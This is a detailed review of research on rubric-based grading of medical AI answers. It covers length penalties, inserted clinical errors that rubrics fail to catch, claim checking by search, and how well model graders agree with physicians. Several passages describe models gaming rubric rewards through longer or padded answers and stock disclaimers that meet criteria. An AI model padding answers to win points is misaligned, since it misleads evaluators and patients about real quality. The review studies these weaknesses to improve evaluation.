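| Claude Opus 5 | 38.29 | 31.97 | 67.94 | 57.76 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT (KMed's starting model) | 22.95 | 18.50 | 37.92 | 34.17 |

Adjusting for length raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HealthBench Hard because its answers averaged only about 1,700 characters. The tracking site LLM Reference lists a similar gain in OpenAI's own results for the model, from 31.1 to 33.1, with an average answer of 1,751 characters. KMed-31B had the best unadjusted score but fell behind both proprietary models after the adjustment, and its lead over its starting model shrank from 18.9 points to 6.8. On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment reversed the order of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

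The adjustment can also show when a training method works mainly by making answers longer. In another experiment in *KMed-31B Technical Report*, the researchers trained one version of their model on the sum of separately graded criteria and another on a single rating based on the whole rubric.

| Reward | Positive criteria met in training | HealthBench Hard | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate criteria | 89.6% | 56.19 | 3.82 |
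| One overall rating | 72.9% | 50.50 | 31.94 |

Adding up separate criteria looked almost 6 points better before the adjustment but 28 points worse after it. The model trained this way wrote final answers about twice as long. The researchers suggest that an overall rating stops rising once more detail no longer changes the grader's impression.

The formula's linear adjustment is reasonable for moderate differences in length but gives strange results at the extremes. A blank answer is 2,000 characters under the reference length, so it would gain 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard. If it incurred no rubric penalties, it would outscore the model, whose adjusted score is 3.82.

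### What a length penalty misses

A length penalty treats true and false sentences the same. On HealthBench Professional, the length penalty for adding the dangerous claim "Aspirin is safe for babies" lowers the score by less than a tenth of a point. Deleting the instruction to have the baby examined today raises the score by about as much. Any larger change in the score has to come from the rubric.

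The length penalty also does not remove the incentive to add stock sentences that satisfy criteria. In a rubric with 30 equally weighted criteria, each one is worth 3.3 points. A 100-character disclaimer loses only 0.29 points on HealthBench Professional, so adding it raises the score if it meets even one criterion. The added text would have to exceed 1,100 characters before the penalty cancelled that gain. The penalty therefore works best against padding that earns no points and against criteria that take a lot of text to meet.

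Shortening an answer can also remove useful content. Cruz and Rey-Blanco told their system to cut wordiness but never clinical content, which reduced its average answer on HealthBench Professional from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. Its score with GPT-5.4 as grader rose from 0.617 to 0.627, but the smaller length penalty alone should have added about 0.047. If both scores include the penalty, as the paper implies, the score before the penalty fell by about 0.036, so the shorter answers probably met fewer criteria. The 0.010 gain is also smaller than the uncertainty they report (about 0.023).

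### When a longer answer is better

Some medical tasks need long answers. About 27% of HealthBench Professional is writing and documentation, such as clinical notes and summaries. A complete discharge summary of 5,000 characters loses 8.8 points for its length, even if the next doctor needs every line. A patient's vague question may also need a longer answer that covers several possible situations or asks for the missing details.

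In Cruz and Rey-Blanco's data, answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. Cruz and Rey-Blanco say the shortest answers left out important clinical facts. These averages come from different questions, so they don't show that lengthening a particular answer would improve it, but they are a good reason not to treat brevity as a goal in itself.

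Content that responds to the user's situation can be worth its length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* describes a prompt that tells a model to ask for missing information that could change the answer and to check the request for mistaken assumptions. All four models tested scored higher on HealthBench Professional with this prompt, before and after the length adjustment.

A benchmark can also set a different reference length for each type of task. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* uses the median length of ten models' ordinary answers at each of its levels (1,151 characters at one level). Its penalty, 2.9 points per 500 characters, is about twice as steep as HealthBench Professional's. Separate reference lengths are fairer to tasks that need longer answers, but the median reflects how much models usually write, not how much a clinician or patient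 needs. If all ten models write too much, an answer of typical length will be too long and still lose no points.

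## Medical errors that leave the score unchanged

*When Rubrics Fail*, by Farrow, Li and colleagues, opens with two versions of a medical answer. One gives a safe instruction, and the other gives a dose a hundred times too high. The same grader, using the same rubric, gave them indistinguishable scores.

The rubric in the warfarin example has the same weakness. An answer that warns of bleeding and recommends an INR check in four days scores 11/11. If it also told the patient to take 500 mg of warfarin a day instead of 5 mg, a grader who applied the rubric correctly would still give it 11/11, because no criterion covers the warfarin dose.

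### Comparing correct and false answers

Farrow and colleagues first used MedHallu to test how well rubrics separate true answers from false ones. This dataset pairs a correct answer to each medical research question with a false one. The correct answers come from the abstracts of published papers. A language model wrote the false answers to resemble the correct ones, and three strong models then tried to spot them. A pair's difficulty rating rises with the number of these models that failed.

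The researchers started with 1,000 pairs but dropped 510 in which the correct answer made sense only alongside its source, for example because it referred to "our findings". False answers rarely did this, so a grader could have favoured the correct ones for their style. The remaining 490 pairs went through three kinds of rubric:

- **Generic:** 12 handwritten criteria shared by all questions, such as one requiring the answer to be free of factual errors.
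- **OpenRubrics:** about 8 criteria per question from a model trained to write rubrics, with instructions to stick to general principles.
- **RubricHub:** about 29 criteria per question, many of which name particular facts.

When a question is about the cause of type 1 diabetes, a grader using a generic criterion checks whether the answer is factually correct. With a specific criterion, the grader checks whether the answer says that the immune system attacks the insulin-producing cells in the pancreas.

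The measure of success is the paired AUROC, which is the chance that the correct answer in a pair scores higher, with ties counted as half:

**paired AUROC = share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher + ½ × share of pairs that tie**

Suppose a rubric scores ten pairs of answers. The correct answer scores higher in five, the two tie in three, and the false answer scores higher in two. The paired AUROC is 0.5 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.65. A perfect rubric gets 1. A rubric that ties every pair gets 0.5, and so does one that picks winners at random, so knowing the share of ties helps distinguish them.

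The table gives the result for each rubric and grader, with the 195 hard pairs in parentheses.

| Rubric | Qwen3-14B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.583 (0.397) | 0.649 (0.500) | 0.794 (0.641) |
| OpenRubrics | 0.626 (0.513) | 0.658 (0.582) | 0.669 (0.580) |
| RubricHub | 0.785 (0.736) | 0.817 (0.767) | 0.826 (0.792) |

Detailed criteria helped the weakest grader, Qwen3-14B, the most. A criterion that states the right fact can make up for knowledge the grader lacks. With the generic rubric, Qwen3-14B did worse than chance on hard pairs: it scored the false answer higher in 46.7% of them and the correct answer higher in 26.2%. With RubricHub's criteria, it did better on hard pairs than GPT-4.1 did with the generic rubric.

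Tailoring criteria to the question is not enough, though. GPT-4.1 did clearly worse with OpenRubrics than with the 12 generic criteria. A likely reason is that three of the generic criteria directly cover factual accuracy, which lets a grader use its medical knowledge.

When RubricHub wrote the criteria, it also had access to the rest of the abstract from which the correct answer came. A small model that only checked whether each answer agreed with that text did nearly as well as the rubrics. Nobody has such a text for most patients' questions, so detailed rubrics would probably do worse in practice.

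### Criteria that check facts

Farrow and colleagues then looked at which of RubricHub's criteria separated the two answers in the hard pairs. They had a language model sort all 5,633 criteria by whether a reference book could settle them. About 79% checked a specific fact that could be looked up, and the rest concerned things like tone, structure or coverage of a topic. Among criteria that at least one answer in a pair met, the fact-checking ones were about twice as likely as the others to be met only by the correct answer.

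The counts behind this comparison look incomplete, because they include no criterion that only the false answer met, yet the false answer outscored the correct one in 19.0% of these pairs. A more direct test was to remove the fact-checking criteria and recalculate the scores.

| Criteria used (GPT-4.1, hard pairs) | Correct answer higher | Tie | False answer higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
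| All | 77.4% | 3.6% | 19.0% | 0.792 |
| Without fact-checking criteria | 46.7% | 39.0% | 14.4% | 0.662 |

Most of the lost wins became ties. Both answers usually got the same verdicts on the remaining criteria, since a false answer can be as clear and well organized as a true one. The removal also cut the average rubric from about 29 criteria to 6, and shorter rubrics produce ties more often, which may explain some of the extra ties. The researchers did not compare this removal with removing the same number of criteria at random.

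### Inserting one error at a time

MedHallu's false answers differ from the correct ones throughout, so the second experiment changed only one thing in each answer:

1. OpenAI's o3 answers a benchmark question.
2. Two other models decide which of 13 types of medical error could fit into the answer. Both have to agree.
3. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite inserts one error and leaves the rest of the answer alone.
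4. A program checks that the edit is small. Another model checks that it contains exactly one error, that the error could affect the patient's care, and that the text still reads naturally. A failed edit gets one more attempt.
5. The benchmark's usual grader scores the original and the edited answer separately, one criterion at a time.

The model that inserted the errors was not given the rubric. This makes the test more realistic than the one in *Automated Rubrics for Reliable Evaluation of Medical Dialogue Systems* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026), which used errors designed to contradict the rubric under test.

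To check whether the errors mattered, Farrow and colleagues showed 117 HealthBench pairs to 12 reviewers: five doctors, four medical students, two senior physiotherapists and a clinical pharmacist. Two reviewers judged each pair. In 80.3% of the 234 reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. In one pair, the edited answer suggested aspirin instead of acetaminophen or ibuprofen for a child with an ear infection. Both reviewers said this could change the child's care and pointed to the harm aspirin can do to children.

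The two reviewers gave the same verdict on 69.2% of the pairs. They disagreed most about edits that strengthened or added to a claim without contradicting it. One such edit attached an invented study to a correct statistic about hair transplants. A physiotherapist said this wouldn't change the patient's management, while a doctor thought it could make the patient more likely to consent. Agreement was 84% for the nine error types that put something directly wrong into the advice or removed a necessary step.

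The 80.3% may be somewhat high, because the reviewers saw the changed passage highlighted and were apparently given no harmless edits to judge. But their verdicts on wrong doses were unanimous, which highlighting seems unlikely to explain.

### Mostly ties

The third benchmark in the experiment, LiveMedBench, takes its questions from real cases that people posted online. On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie.

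| Benchmark | Pairs | Original higher | Tie | Answer with error higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

HealthBench Professional did barely better than chance. Its rubrics have only 2.16 criteria per question on average, compared with 11.45 in the HealthBench sample, so an error is less likely to touch any of them. (The scores evidently leave out that benchmark's length adjustment, which would have broken most of the ties.)

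In some pairs, the answer with the error scored higher, partly because graders are inconsistent. When GPT-4.1 graded all the HealthBench pairs again, 13.1% of them changed between a win, a tie and a loss. If these inconsistencies favour each answer equally often, they could explain all the losses (11.2% of pairs) and an equal number of wins. The error itself would then have lowered the score in only about 20% of pairs.

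Changing the grader model helped only a little. On a similar set of 2,039 HealthBench pairs, the paired AUROC was 0.608 with GPT-4.1, 0.619 with GLM 5.2 and 0.656 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model scored the original answer higher in at most 41% of pairs.

Longer rubrics did not solve the problem either. The paired AUROC was 0.573 on HealthBench questions with 2 to 6 criteria and 0.597 on those with 16 to 31. Ties became rarer with more criteria, but the share of untied pairs in which the original answer scored higher fell from 87.8% to 67.8%. Most of the extra criteria have nothing to do with the error, so when a grader's verdict on one of them changes, it is as likely to favour the wrong answer as the right one.

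### Which errors lower the score

Detection varied greatly by type of error. To see why, Farrow and colleagues had three language models label whether each question-specific criterion was about the content the error changed. The table gives the HealthBench results for 12 of the 13 error types. It leaves out failing to ask for information, which had only six pairs.

| Inserted error | Reviews saying it could change care | Cases with no relevant criterion | Paired AUROC |
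|---|---|---|---|
| Advises waiting when care is urgent | 100% | 24% | 0.846 |
| Recommends the wrong treatment | 94% | 45% | 0.774 |
| Recommends a treatment unsafe for this patient | 94% | 47% | 0.761 |
| Sends the patient to emergency care needlessly | 72% | 47% | 0.675 |
| Leaves out a critical step or warning | 94% | 35% | 0.615 |
| Gives the wrong diagnosis | 78% | 41% | 0.593 |
| Applies a finding to too broad a group | 67% | 64% | 0.552 |
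| Gives the wrong dose or schedule | 100% | 72% | 0.541 |
| Claims too much certainty | 67% | 79% | 0.541 |
| Adds an unsupported diagnosis | 72% | 80% | 0.524 |
| Gives the wrong threshold for action | 100% | 88% | 0.518 |
| Invents a study or guideline | 50% | 95% | 0.516 |

The percentages from the reviews are rough because each type of error had only 18 reviews. But the reviewers judged that the error could change the patient's care in all 18 reviews of wrong doses and all 18 of wrong thresholds, and the rubrics detected neither type reliably. How dangerous an error is to the patient is therefore a poor guide to whether it will lower the score.

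Much of the pattern depends on whether the rubric has a criterion that covers the error. A physician writing a rubric can usually tell that a question is urgent and will add a criterion about emergency care, so dangerous advice to wait tends to lower the score. Across all error types, 66% of the inserted errors had no relevant criterion.

However, even relevant criteria often failed to catch the error. When the researchers compared verdicts on one criterion at a time, relevant criteria had a paired AUROC of only 0.609, compared with 0.541 for HealthBench's shared consensus criteria and 0.508 for irrelevant ones. This may be partly because they defined relevance broadly. A criterion counted as relevant to a dose error if it referred to the drug, even if it didn't mention the dose, so an answer that recommends the right drug at a hundred times the right dose can still meet it.

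### Inserted and natural errors

These figures don't measure what share of real mistakes rubrics miss, because the mix of errors was artificial. The error was an invented study or guideline in 436 of the 1,921 HealthBench pairs, because a model can add one to almost any answer. Without those pairs, the paired AUROC would be about 0.62 instead of 0.59, if each pair counts equally. Some types of error may be much rarer or more common in ordinary use than they were here.

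Natural errors may also be easier to detect, because one mistake often leads to others. A model that reaches the wrong diagnosis will probably recommend the wrong tests and treatment too, and so fail several criteria. The experiment required small edits, at most a few words for a wrong dose. Larger changes seem easier to notice. Sharma (2026), *RubricRobustness*, reversed the meaning of statements in answers and found that graders reliably lowered the score.

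Errors may be harder to detect in better answers. Farrow and colleagues inserted errors into answers by o3 and by OpenBioLLM-70B, a much weaker model on HealthBench. The paired AUROC was 0.608 for o3's answers and 0.664 for OpenBioLLM-70B's. The o3 answers were more than twice as long, but length explained only roughly 35% to 43% of the differences between models, and the rest remains unexplained.

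The main result still holds. A wrong dose is equally dangerous whether a researcher inserted it or a model generated it, and a rubric with no criterion about the dose can't lower the score for it in either case.

### Why no list covers every error

The experiment's fact-checker, described below, found about 32 checkable claims in the average answer. A model can get each claim wrong in several ways, so even one answer has far more possible errors than a rubric has criteria. The physician also has to write the rubric before the answer exists. For example, one model may recommend paracetamol for the patient's pain and another ibuprofen, and each drug has its own doses, interactions and risks.

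A rubric can penalize the most likely mistakes, such as recommending more than the maximum daily dose of paracetamol. Errors that an answer introduces by adding information are especially hard to anticipate, because they may involve something the original question doesn't mention.

A broad criterion such as "contains no factual errors" covers every mistake in principle, but it relies on the grader's own medical knowledge. Graders also apply broad criteria less consistently than detailed ones, though detailed criteria catch only the errors they cover. In the HealthBench experiment, pairs of graders gave the same verdict on 88% to 91% of question-specific criteria, but on only 71% to 82% of criteria shared across questions.

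### Naming the types of error

Between these two extremes, a criterion can name a type of error without specifying the exact mistake. Farrow and colleagues wrote one criterion, worth −7 points, for each of their 13 error types and had GPT-4.1 apply them to the HealthBench answers. GPT-4.1 marked the matching criterion as met for 90.6% of invented studies and guidelines, 86.4% of needless emergency referrals and 61.8% of wrong treatments.

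The results were much worse for doses (30.8%), thresholds (16.7%) and omissions (2.2%). An instruction to look for a wrong threshold doesn't give the grader the correct one.

Most of the criteria seldom applied to the original answers. The exception was failing to ask for information, which GPT-4.1 marked as met in about 45% of them. Some of these verdicts may be right, since o3 may often have needed to ask for more information.

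The 90.6% for invented evidence was misleading. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 still marked the evidence as invented in 29. Sometimes the reason it gave was that a study from 2026 must be fictional because 2026 was in the future. It also marked the evidence as invented in 8 of 10 answers that cited real studies from before 2024. GPT-4.1 seems to have flagged almost any study it didn't recognize. A model trained with this criterion could avoid the penalty by citing no research.

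GPT-4.1 also confused the types of error. More than half of the answers with a wrong treatment, an unsafe treatment or a needless emergency referral met at least one criterion for a different error. If each match deducts 7 points, a single mistake can lower the score by 14 or more, depending on how many criteria it meets.

### Checking claims by search

A fact-checker can start from the answer's claims instead of a list prepared in advance. Farrow and colleagues built a simple version in which GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, turned each claim into a Google search, and decided whether the results supported it. They tested it on 380 HealthBench pairs with tied rubric scores. They left out omissions because the checker can only look up claims that the answer makes.

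The checker identified the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs and marked it as unsupported in 87.5% of those cases. It therefore flagged about 78% of the errors, none of which had changed the rubric score. Among the errors it identified as claims, it flagged every invented study or guideline and 93.8% of wrong doses, but only 73.3% of wrong thresholds.

However, the checker also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. According to the paper's appendix, this figure comes from running the same check on the original wording of the altered claim. If so, the checker flagged the wrong version 78% of the time and the original version 55% of the time, a difference of only about 23 percentage points. A benchmark that deducted points for every flag would penalize many answers for statements that may be true.

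The checker raises so many flags partly because it has only two verdicts. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a yes-or-no check tends to accept a claim only if a source supports it exactly, and to reject claims for many reasons. Medical studies and guidelines also often disagree. The paper therefore uses four verdicts: supported, refuted, no evidence and ambiguous.

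A benchmark could use these verdicts to penalize only refuted claims. This should reduce false alarms, but many invented studies would also go unpenalized, because a search for a study that doesn't exist usually finds nothing that refutes it.

Checking is also slow and expensive. Farrow and colleagues considered MedScore, a fact-checking method designed for medicine, but it split the average answer into about 170 claims, and verifying them all would have exceeded their budget.

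### When the original may also be wrong

Nobody verified that o3's original answers were correct. This matters little for the comparison of rubric scores, because any other mistakes appear in both answers in a pair. But it makes the 55.3% hard to interpret, because some of the flagged claims may be real errors by o3 and others may be sound advice for which the search found no good source.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) avoided this problem by inserting errors only into runs that had passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter set of rules. The runs came from AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated patient record system. Because the runs had passed both checks, any flag on an unaltered run was probably a false alarm.

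Six language models then judged the runs. They flagged 56% of the correct runs when they saw only the task and the agent's final answer, but only 6% to 8% when they also saw the agent's actions and the data from the patient records. With this extra information, they also distinguished faulty runs from correct ones far better. These tasks are narrower than open medical advice, and the records usually determine what the agent should have done. A search-based checker for medical advice may not flag so few correct answers, but better sources would probably help it too.

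In 38 runs, Ghafouri deleted a laboratory check that the agent needed to make before placing the order. The benchmark's own grader, which checks orders against fixed rules, passed all 38 runs.

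## Do rubric scores agree with expert judgement?

A model grader can agree with experts about single criteria, about whole answers, or about which of several models is best. Agreement at one level doesn't guarantee agreement at the others. The grader can match a physician's verdict on every criterion and still give the answer a score the physician would reject, for example when no criterion covers a dangerous dose. A grader that misjudges many single criteria can still rank models correctly if its mistakes cancel out over thousands of answers.

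Most of the evidence is about single criteria, which are the easiest to test. Researchers give a physician and the grader the same answer and the same criterion, then compare their verdicts.

### Measuring agreement on a criterion

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of identical verdicts, but it can make a useless grader look good. In HealthBench's collection of physician verdicts, 77% are "met", so a grader that marked every criterion as met without reading the answer would agree with the physicians 77% of the time.

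HealthBench uses macro-F1 instead, so that "met" and "not met" count equally. The F1 for "met" is:

**F1 = 2 × "met" verdicts that both gave ÷ (the grader's "met" verdicts + the physician's "met" verdicts)**

The F1 for "not met" is calculated the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose a physician marks 77 of 100 criteria as met. A grader that always says "met" has an F1 of 2 × 77 ÷ (100 + 77), or 0.87, for "met". Its F1 for "not met" is 0, because it never finds an unmet criterion. Its macro-F1 is therefore about 0.44.

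Two other common measures, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, subtract the agreement expected by chance. AC1's estimate of chance agreement is much lower than kappa's when one verdict is far more common than the other. The table compares the grader that marks every criterion "met" with a hypothetical grader that correctly identifies 68 of the 77 met criteria and 12 of the 23 unmet ones.

| Grader | Identical verdicts | Macro-F1 | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
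|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "met" | 77% | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Reads the answer | 80% | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

The second grader is clearly more useful, but its share of identical verdicts is only slightly higher, and the two graders have almost the same AC1. A high AC1 can therefore result simply from one verdict being much more common than the other. The second grader's macro-F1 of 0.71 is not impressive either, since it misses nearly half of the unmet criteria.

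### How far physicians agree with one another

GPT-4.1, HealthBench's grader, has a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts, about the same as the invented grader. Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time, and agreed with the model about as often. These percentages are probably macro-F1 scores, because the physicians' macro-F1 against one another ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's themes.

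Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion. Nearly all pairings of an answer with a criterion were judged by exactly two physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of them. Two physicians who each marked a random 77% of criteria as met would agree about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²), so the observed 77.5% agreement is only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

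Borgohain and Mariathas split the variation in the verdicts into parts to find the source of the disagreement. A physician's general strictness or leniency accounted for 2.4%, and removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual habits lowered the share of disputed cases by 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%, because answers meet some criteria far more often than others. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case.

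They treat this remainder as noise in the physicians' judgement, but some of it must come from real differences between answers. Their calculation has no separate term for the answer, and verdicts should differ between answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't. A rough estimate from the 22.5% is that disagreement accounts for about 60 of the 81.8 percentage points and real differences between answers for about 20. Some of the disagreement may also come from individual physicians judging inconsistently, but this can't be measured because no physician graded the same case twice.

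Neither medical specialty nor HealthBench's own labels explained much of the remainder. A model that used features such as the answer's length and the criterion's wording predicted disputes only slightly better than chance. Benchmark designers therefore can't easily pick out the doubtful verdicts and send only those to another physician.

Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians had agreed beforehand on a separate set of labels for the kind of uncertainty in some of the conversations.

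| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more than usual when medicine had no settled answer. One explanation is that they can agree on how to handle an open question, for example by admitting that the evidence is unclear. Missing facts are different because physicians may make different assumptions about them. If a parent writes that a child feels hot but doesn't give the child's age, one physician may picture a newborn who needs to be seen today, while another may picture a toddler who can stay at home.

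Even if supplying the missing facts brought the last group's dispute rate down to the level of the others, the share of disputed cases in the table would fall only from about 19% to 13%. Nor can the facts be supplied in context-seeking conversations, which leave out information on purpose and had the highest dispute rate, at 30.0%. Their criteria could instead state exactly which question the answer has to ask.

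These verdicts all concern HealthBench's 34 shared criteria. About 70% of those criteria require a value judgement, such as whether an explanation is adequate, and physicians might well agree more often on criteria that name a specific fact.

### Model graders that are stricter than physicians

The test by Zheng and colleagues mostly used criteria written for a particular case. Two groups of physicians separately graded answers from 11 models to 250 ClinConsensus cases. With 30 criteria per case, each group made 82,500 decisions. One group had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents (doctors still in specialist training), and the other had 45 more senior physicians. Agreement between the two groups, measured by macro-F1, averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model had written the answers.

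The researchers then compared three model graders with each group. One was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and another was the same model after training on physicians' verdicts.

| Grader | Macro-F1, mostly residents | Macro-F1, senior physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' verdicts | 0.844 | 0.808 |

The trained grader agreed with each group better than the groups usually agreed with each other. This is possible because it learns from many physicians and doesn't repeat one person's lapses. But it apparently learned from verdicts on other models' answers to the same 250 cases, so it may have learned how physicians apply those particular criteria. It could agree with physicians less on new cases.

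GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than the untrained small model, partly because it marked fewer criteria as met than the physicians did. Its rate was 36.9%, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two groups of physicians.

*MedRealMM* has a similar result. Three model graders and a panel of physicians applied 1,797 criteria to 200 answers by Claude Opus 4.7.

| Grader | Average score | AC1 with physicians |
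|---|---|---|
| Physician panel | 59.47 | |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.71 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 52.03 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 | 49.33 | 0.81 |

The physicians' average score was 7 to 10 points higher than the models'. The models agreed with one another more closely (0.87 to 0.89) than with the physicians, so checking one model against another wouldn't reveal the difference. GPT-5's agreement with physicians (AC1) was 0.920 on negative criteria and 0.768 on positive ones. Agreement on negative criteria is probably easier because most answers avoid most of the listed errors. The gap in scores comes mainly from the positive criteria, for which physicians gave credit more readily than the models did.

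It isn't obvious which side is right. Zheng and colleagues report that the two groups of physicians often disagreed about answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who shouldn't take a drug. A physician can fill in such a gap from experience and give credit. A strict reading may be fairer when the answer is meant for patients, who can't fill in the gap themselves.

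If the frontier models that Mahmoud and colleagues used as their reference are also stricter than physicians, the true rate of false credit is lower than they report. However, this wouldn't explain why the rate rose during training with the weak grader.

### Agreement on whole answers

Even high agreement between the grader and physicians on individual criteria shows only that the grader applies them much as physicians do. It can't show that the criteria cover what matters, that their weights are sensible, or that an answer is free of errors the criteria miss. Checking these things requires comparing rubric scores with experts' judgements of whole answers, preferably from experts who haven't seen the rubric.

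*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test. A small model turned verified physicians' replies to the benchmark's 2,756 cases into criteria. Two physicians then graded answers to 50 of the cases, which had 292 criteria in total. The researchers compared the physicians' scores with those of GPT-4.1, which applied the rubric, and of a model that rated each answer directly.

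Rubric scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for direct ratings. (A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.) The direct ratings were mostly too high and, according to Yan and colleagues, failed to penalize some dangerous omissions, such as a missed contraindication.

However, the comparison favours the rubric, because the physicians and GPT-4.1 appear to have scored the answers with the same criteria, which the direct grader never saw. A direct grader that penalised a serious error outside the rubric would have agreed less with the physicians. With only 50 cases, the plausible ranges also overlap, at roughly 0.31 to 0.71 for rubric grading and −0.02 to 0.50 for direct grading.

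Seen this way, 0.54 is rather low. On single criteria, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians at a macro-F1 of 0.76, while the physicians agreed with each other at 0.89. But these cases have only about six criteria each, so one wrong verdict can change the score a lot. The scores of individual answers can therefore be unreliable even when agreement on criteria looks good.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report much closer agreement for RubricsTree, a Google Research system for grading health assistants that use data from wearable sensors. It has more than 100 yes-or-no criteria arranged in a tree, and a model selects the ones relevant to each question. The researchers compared it with an earlier method in which a model rates answers on general principles. They measured how well each method's scores agreed with those of a panel of six experts using the intraclass correlation, which is close to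 1 when two raters' scores rise and fall together. The correlation was 0.291 for the earlier method and 0.876 for RubricsTree.

Agreement on single criteria, measured with Cohen's kappa, also improved for every type of question:

| Type of question | General principles | RubricsTree |
|---|---|---|
| Health data | 0.567 | 1.000 |
| Advice and action plans | 0.364 | 0.806 |
| Symptoms | 0.540 | 0.724 |
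| Medical explanations | 0.304 | 0.657 |
| **Overall** | **0.431** | **0.787** |

Since kappa compares verdicts on the same criterion, the experts must have used each method's own criteria. The gains therefore show that people and models agree more easily on specific yes-or-no questions than on general ratings, but not that experts would have reached similar scores by their own standards. Only one of the six experts was an experienced physician, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

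They also gave the health assistant false readings, such as a wrong blood pressure, and graded its answers again to see how the scores changed. RubricsTree lowered the score in 97% to 100% of cases, while the earlier method did so in 49% to 58%. RubricsTree did far better than HealthBench's rubrics did with inserted errors, where ties were the most common result. This is probably because many of RubricsTree's criteria refer to the user's own data, so they directly cover this kind of error.

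*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of second opinions on difficult cases, reports two other studies that found larger differences between model graders and clinicians. In the first, Shi and colleagues found that ratings of real cases by more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. In the second, Williams and colleagues compared five model graders with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best grader reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of the criteria, and combining several graders into a jury helped little.

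Bokov and colleagues contrast these findings with earlier work on clinical summaries, where some models agreed closely with physicians. Both results can be right, because checking a summary against its source is a narrower task than deciding whether a treatment is appropriate. But they mean that a single agreement figure can hide a poor result on the criteria that matter most, since a grader could agree with physicians about completeness and still be unreliable about safety.

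For this reason, Bokov and colleagues check their grader on each criterion separately. Six physicians rated opinions on 110 cases. The researchers used 80 of these cases to adjust the grader's instructions one criterion at a time, and kept the other 30 to test the new instructions.

### What clinicians prefer and what they rate as safe

One way to check a rubric is to ask clinicians which of two answers is better. Their choice doesn't depend on the rubric's criteria, which avoids the problem in the LiveMedBench and RubricsTree tests, but it may reflect something other than safety. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Preferred, Not Safer*, using 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians in 28 countries.

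The clinicians didn't know which model had written each answer. They chose one answer and rated both on several qualities from −2 to +2, where a negative number means a clinically significant problem. For 5,168 comparisons with complete data, the researchers checked each clinician's choice against the same clinician's ratings.

| Quality | Preferred answer rated worse | Preferred answer rated worse or equal |
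|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 45.3% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor substitute for a safety rating, but the table supports a milder claim. Clinicians rarely chose an answer they had rated as less safe. In most of the remaining cases in the last column, they had rated the two answers as equally safe and presumably chose on other grounds, which is reasonable. The main weakness of a preference is that it is relative. If both answers are dangerous, the clinician still has to pick one, and the vote doesn't show that both were dangerous.

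The researchers also tested how well different features explained the choices, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which the researchers call surface features, scored 0.588. All the features together scored 0.731, so the two groups overlap heavily, and the surface features add only about 0.18 to the score for accuracy and harmlessness. Calling completeness a surface feature is also questionable, since an incomplete answer may be missing an emergency referral.

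The evidence is clearer for length. The answers clinicians preferred were longer on average, although clinicians rated 49.7% of the longer answers as having a problem with harmlessness, compared with 22.6% of the shorter ones. This suggests that clinicians comparing answers side by side can, like the rubrics, reward extra content. It doesn't show that length itself is harmful, because harder questions probably lead to answers that are both longer and worse.

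So clinicians might not have preferred an untrained model's shorter answers, as the rubric-free judges did. But even if clinicians like some extra detail, they may not want the trained model's answers, which were nearly three times as long.

### The order of models

Readers of a benchmark usually care most about which model is better, and a grader's random mistakes have little effect on that ranking. Suppose one model meets 50% of the criteria and another meets 45%, and the grader gets a random 20% of its verdicts wrong. With enough questions, the models score 50% and 47%, which narrows the gap but keeps them in the same order.

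Mistakes that favour one model are more serious. If the grader wrongly credits the weaker model with one in ten of its unmet criteria but makes no other mistakes, that model scores 50.5% and moves ahead. A verbose model could gain this advantage if the grader often mistakes a related sentence for the required one.

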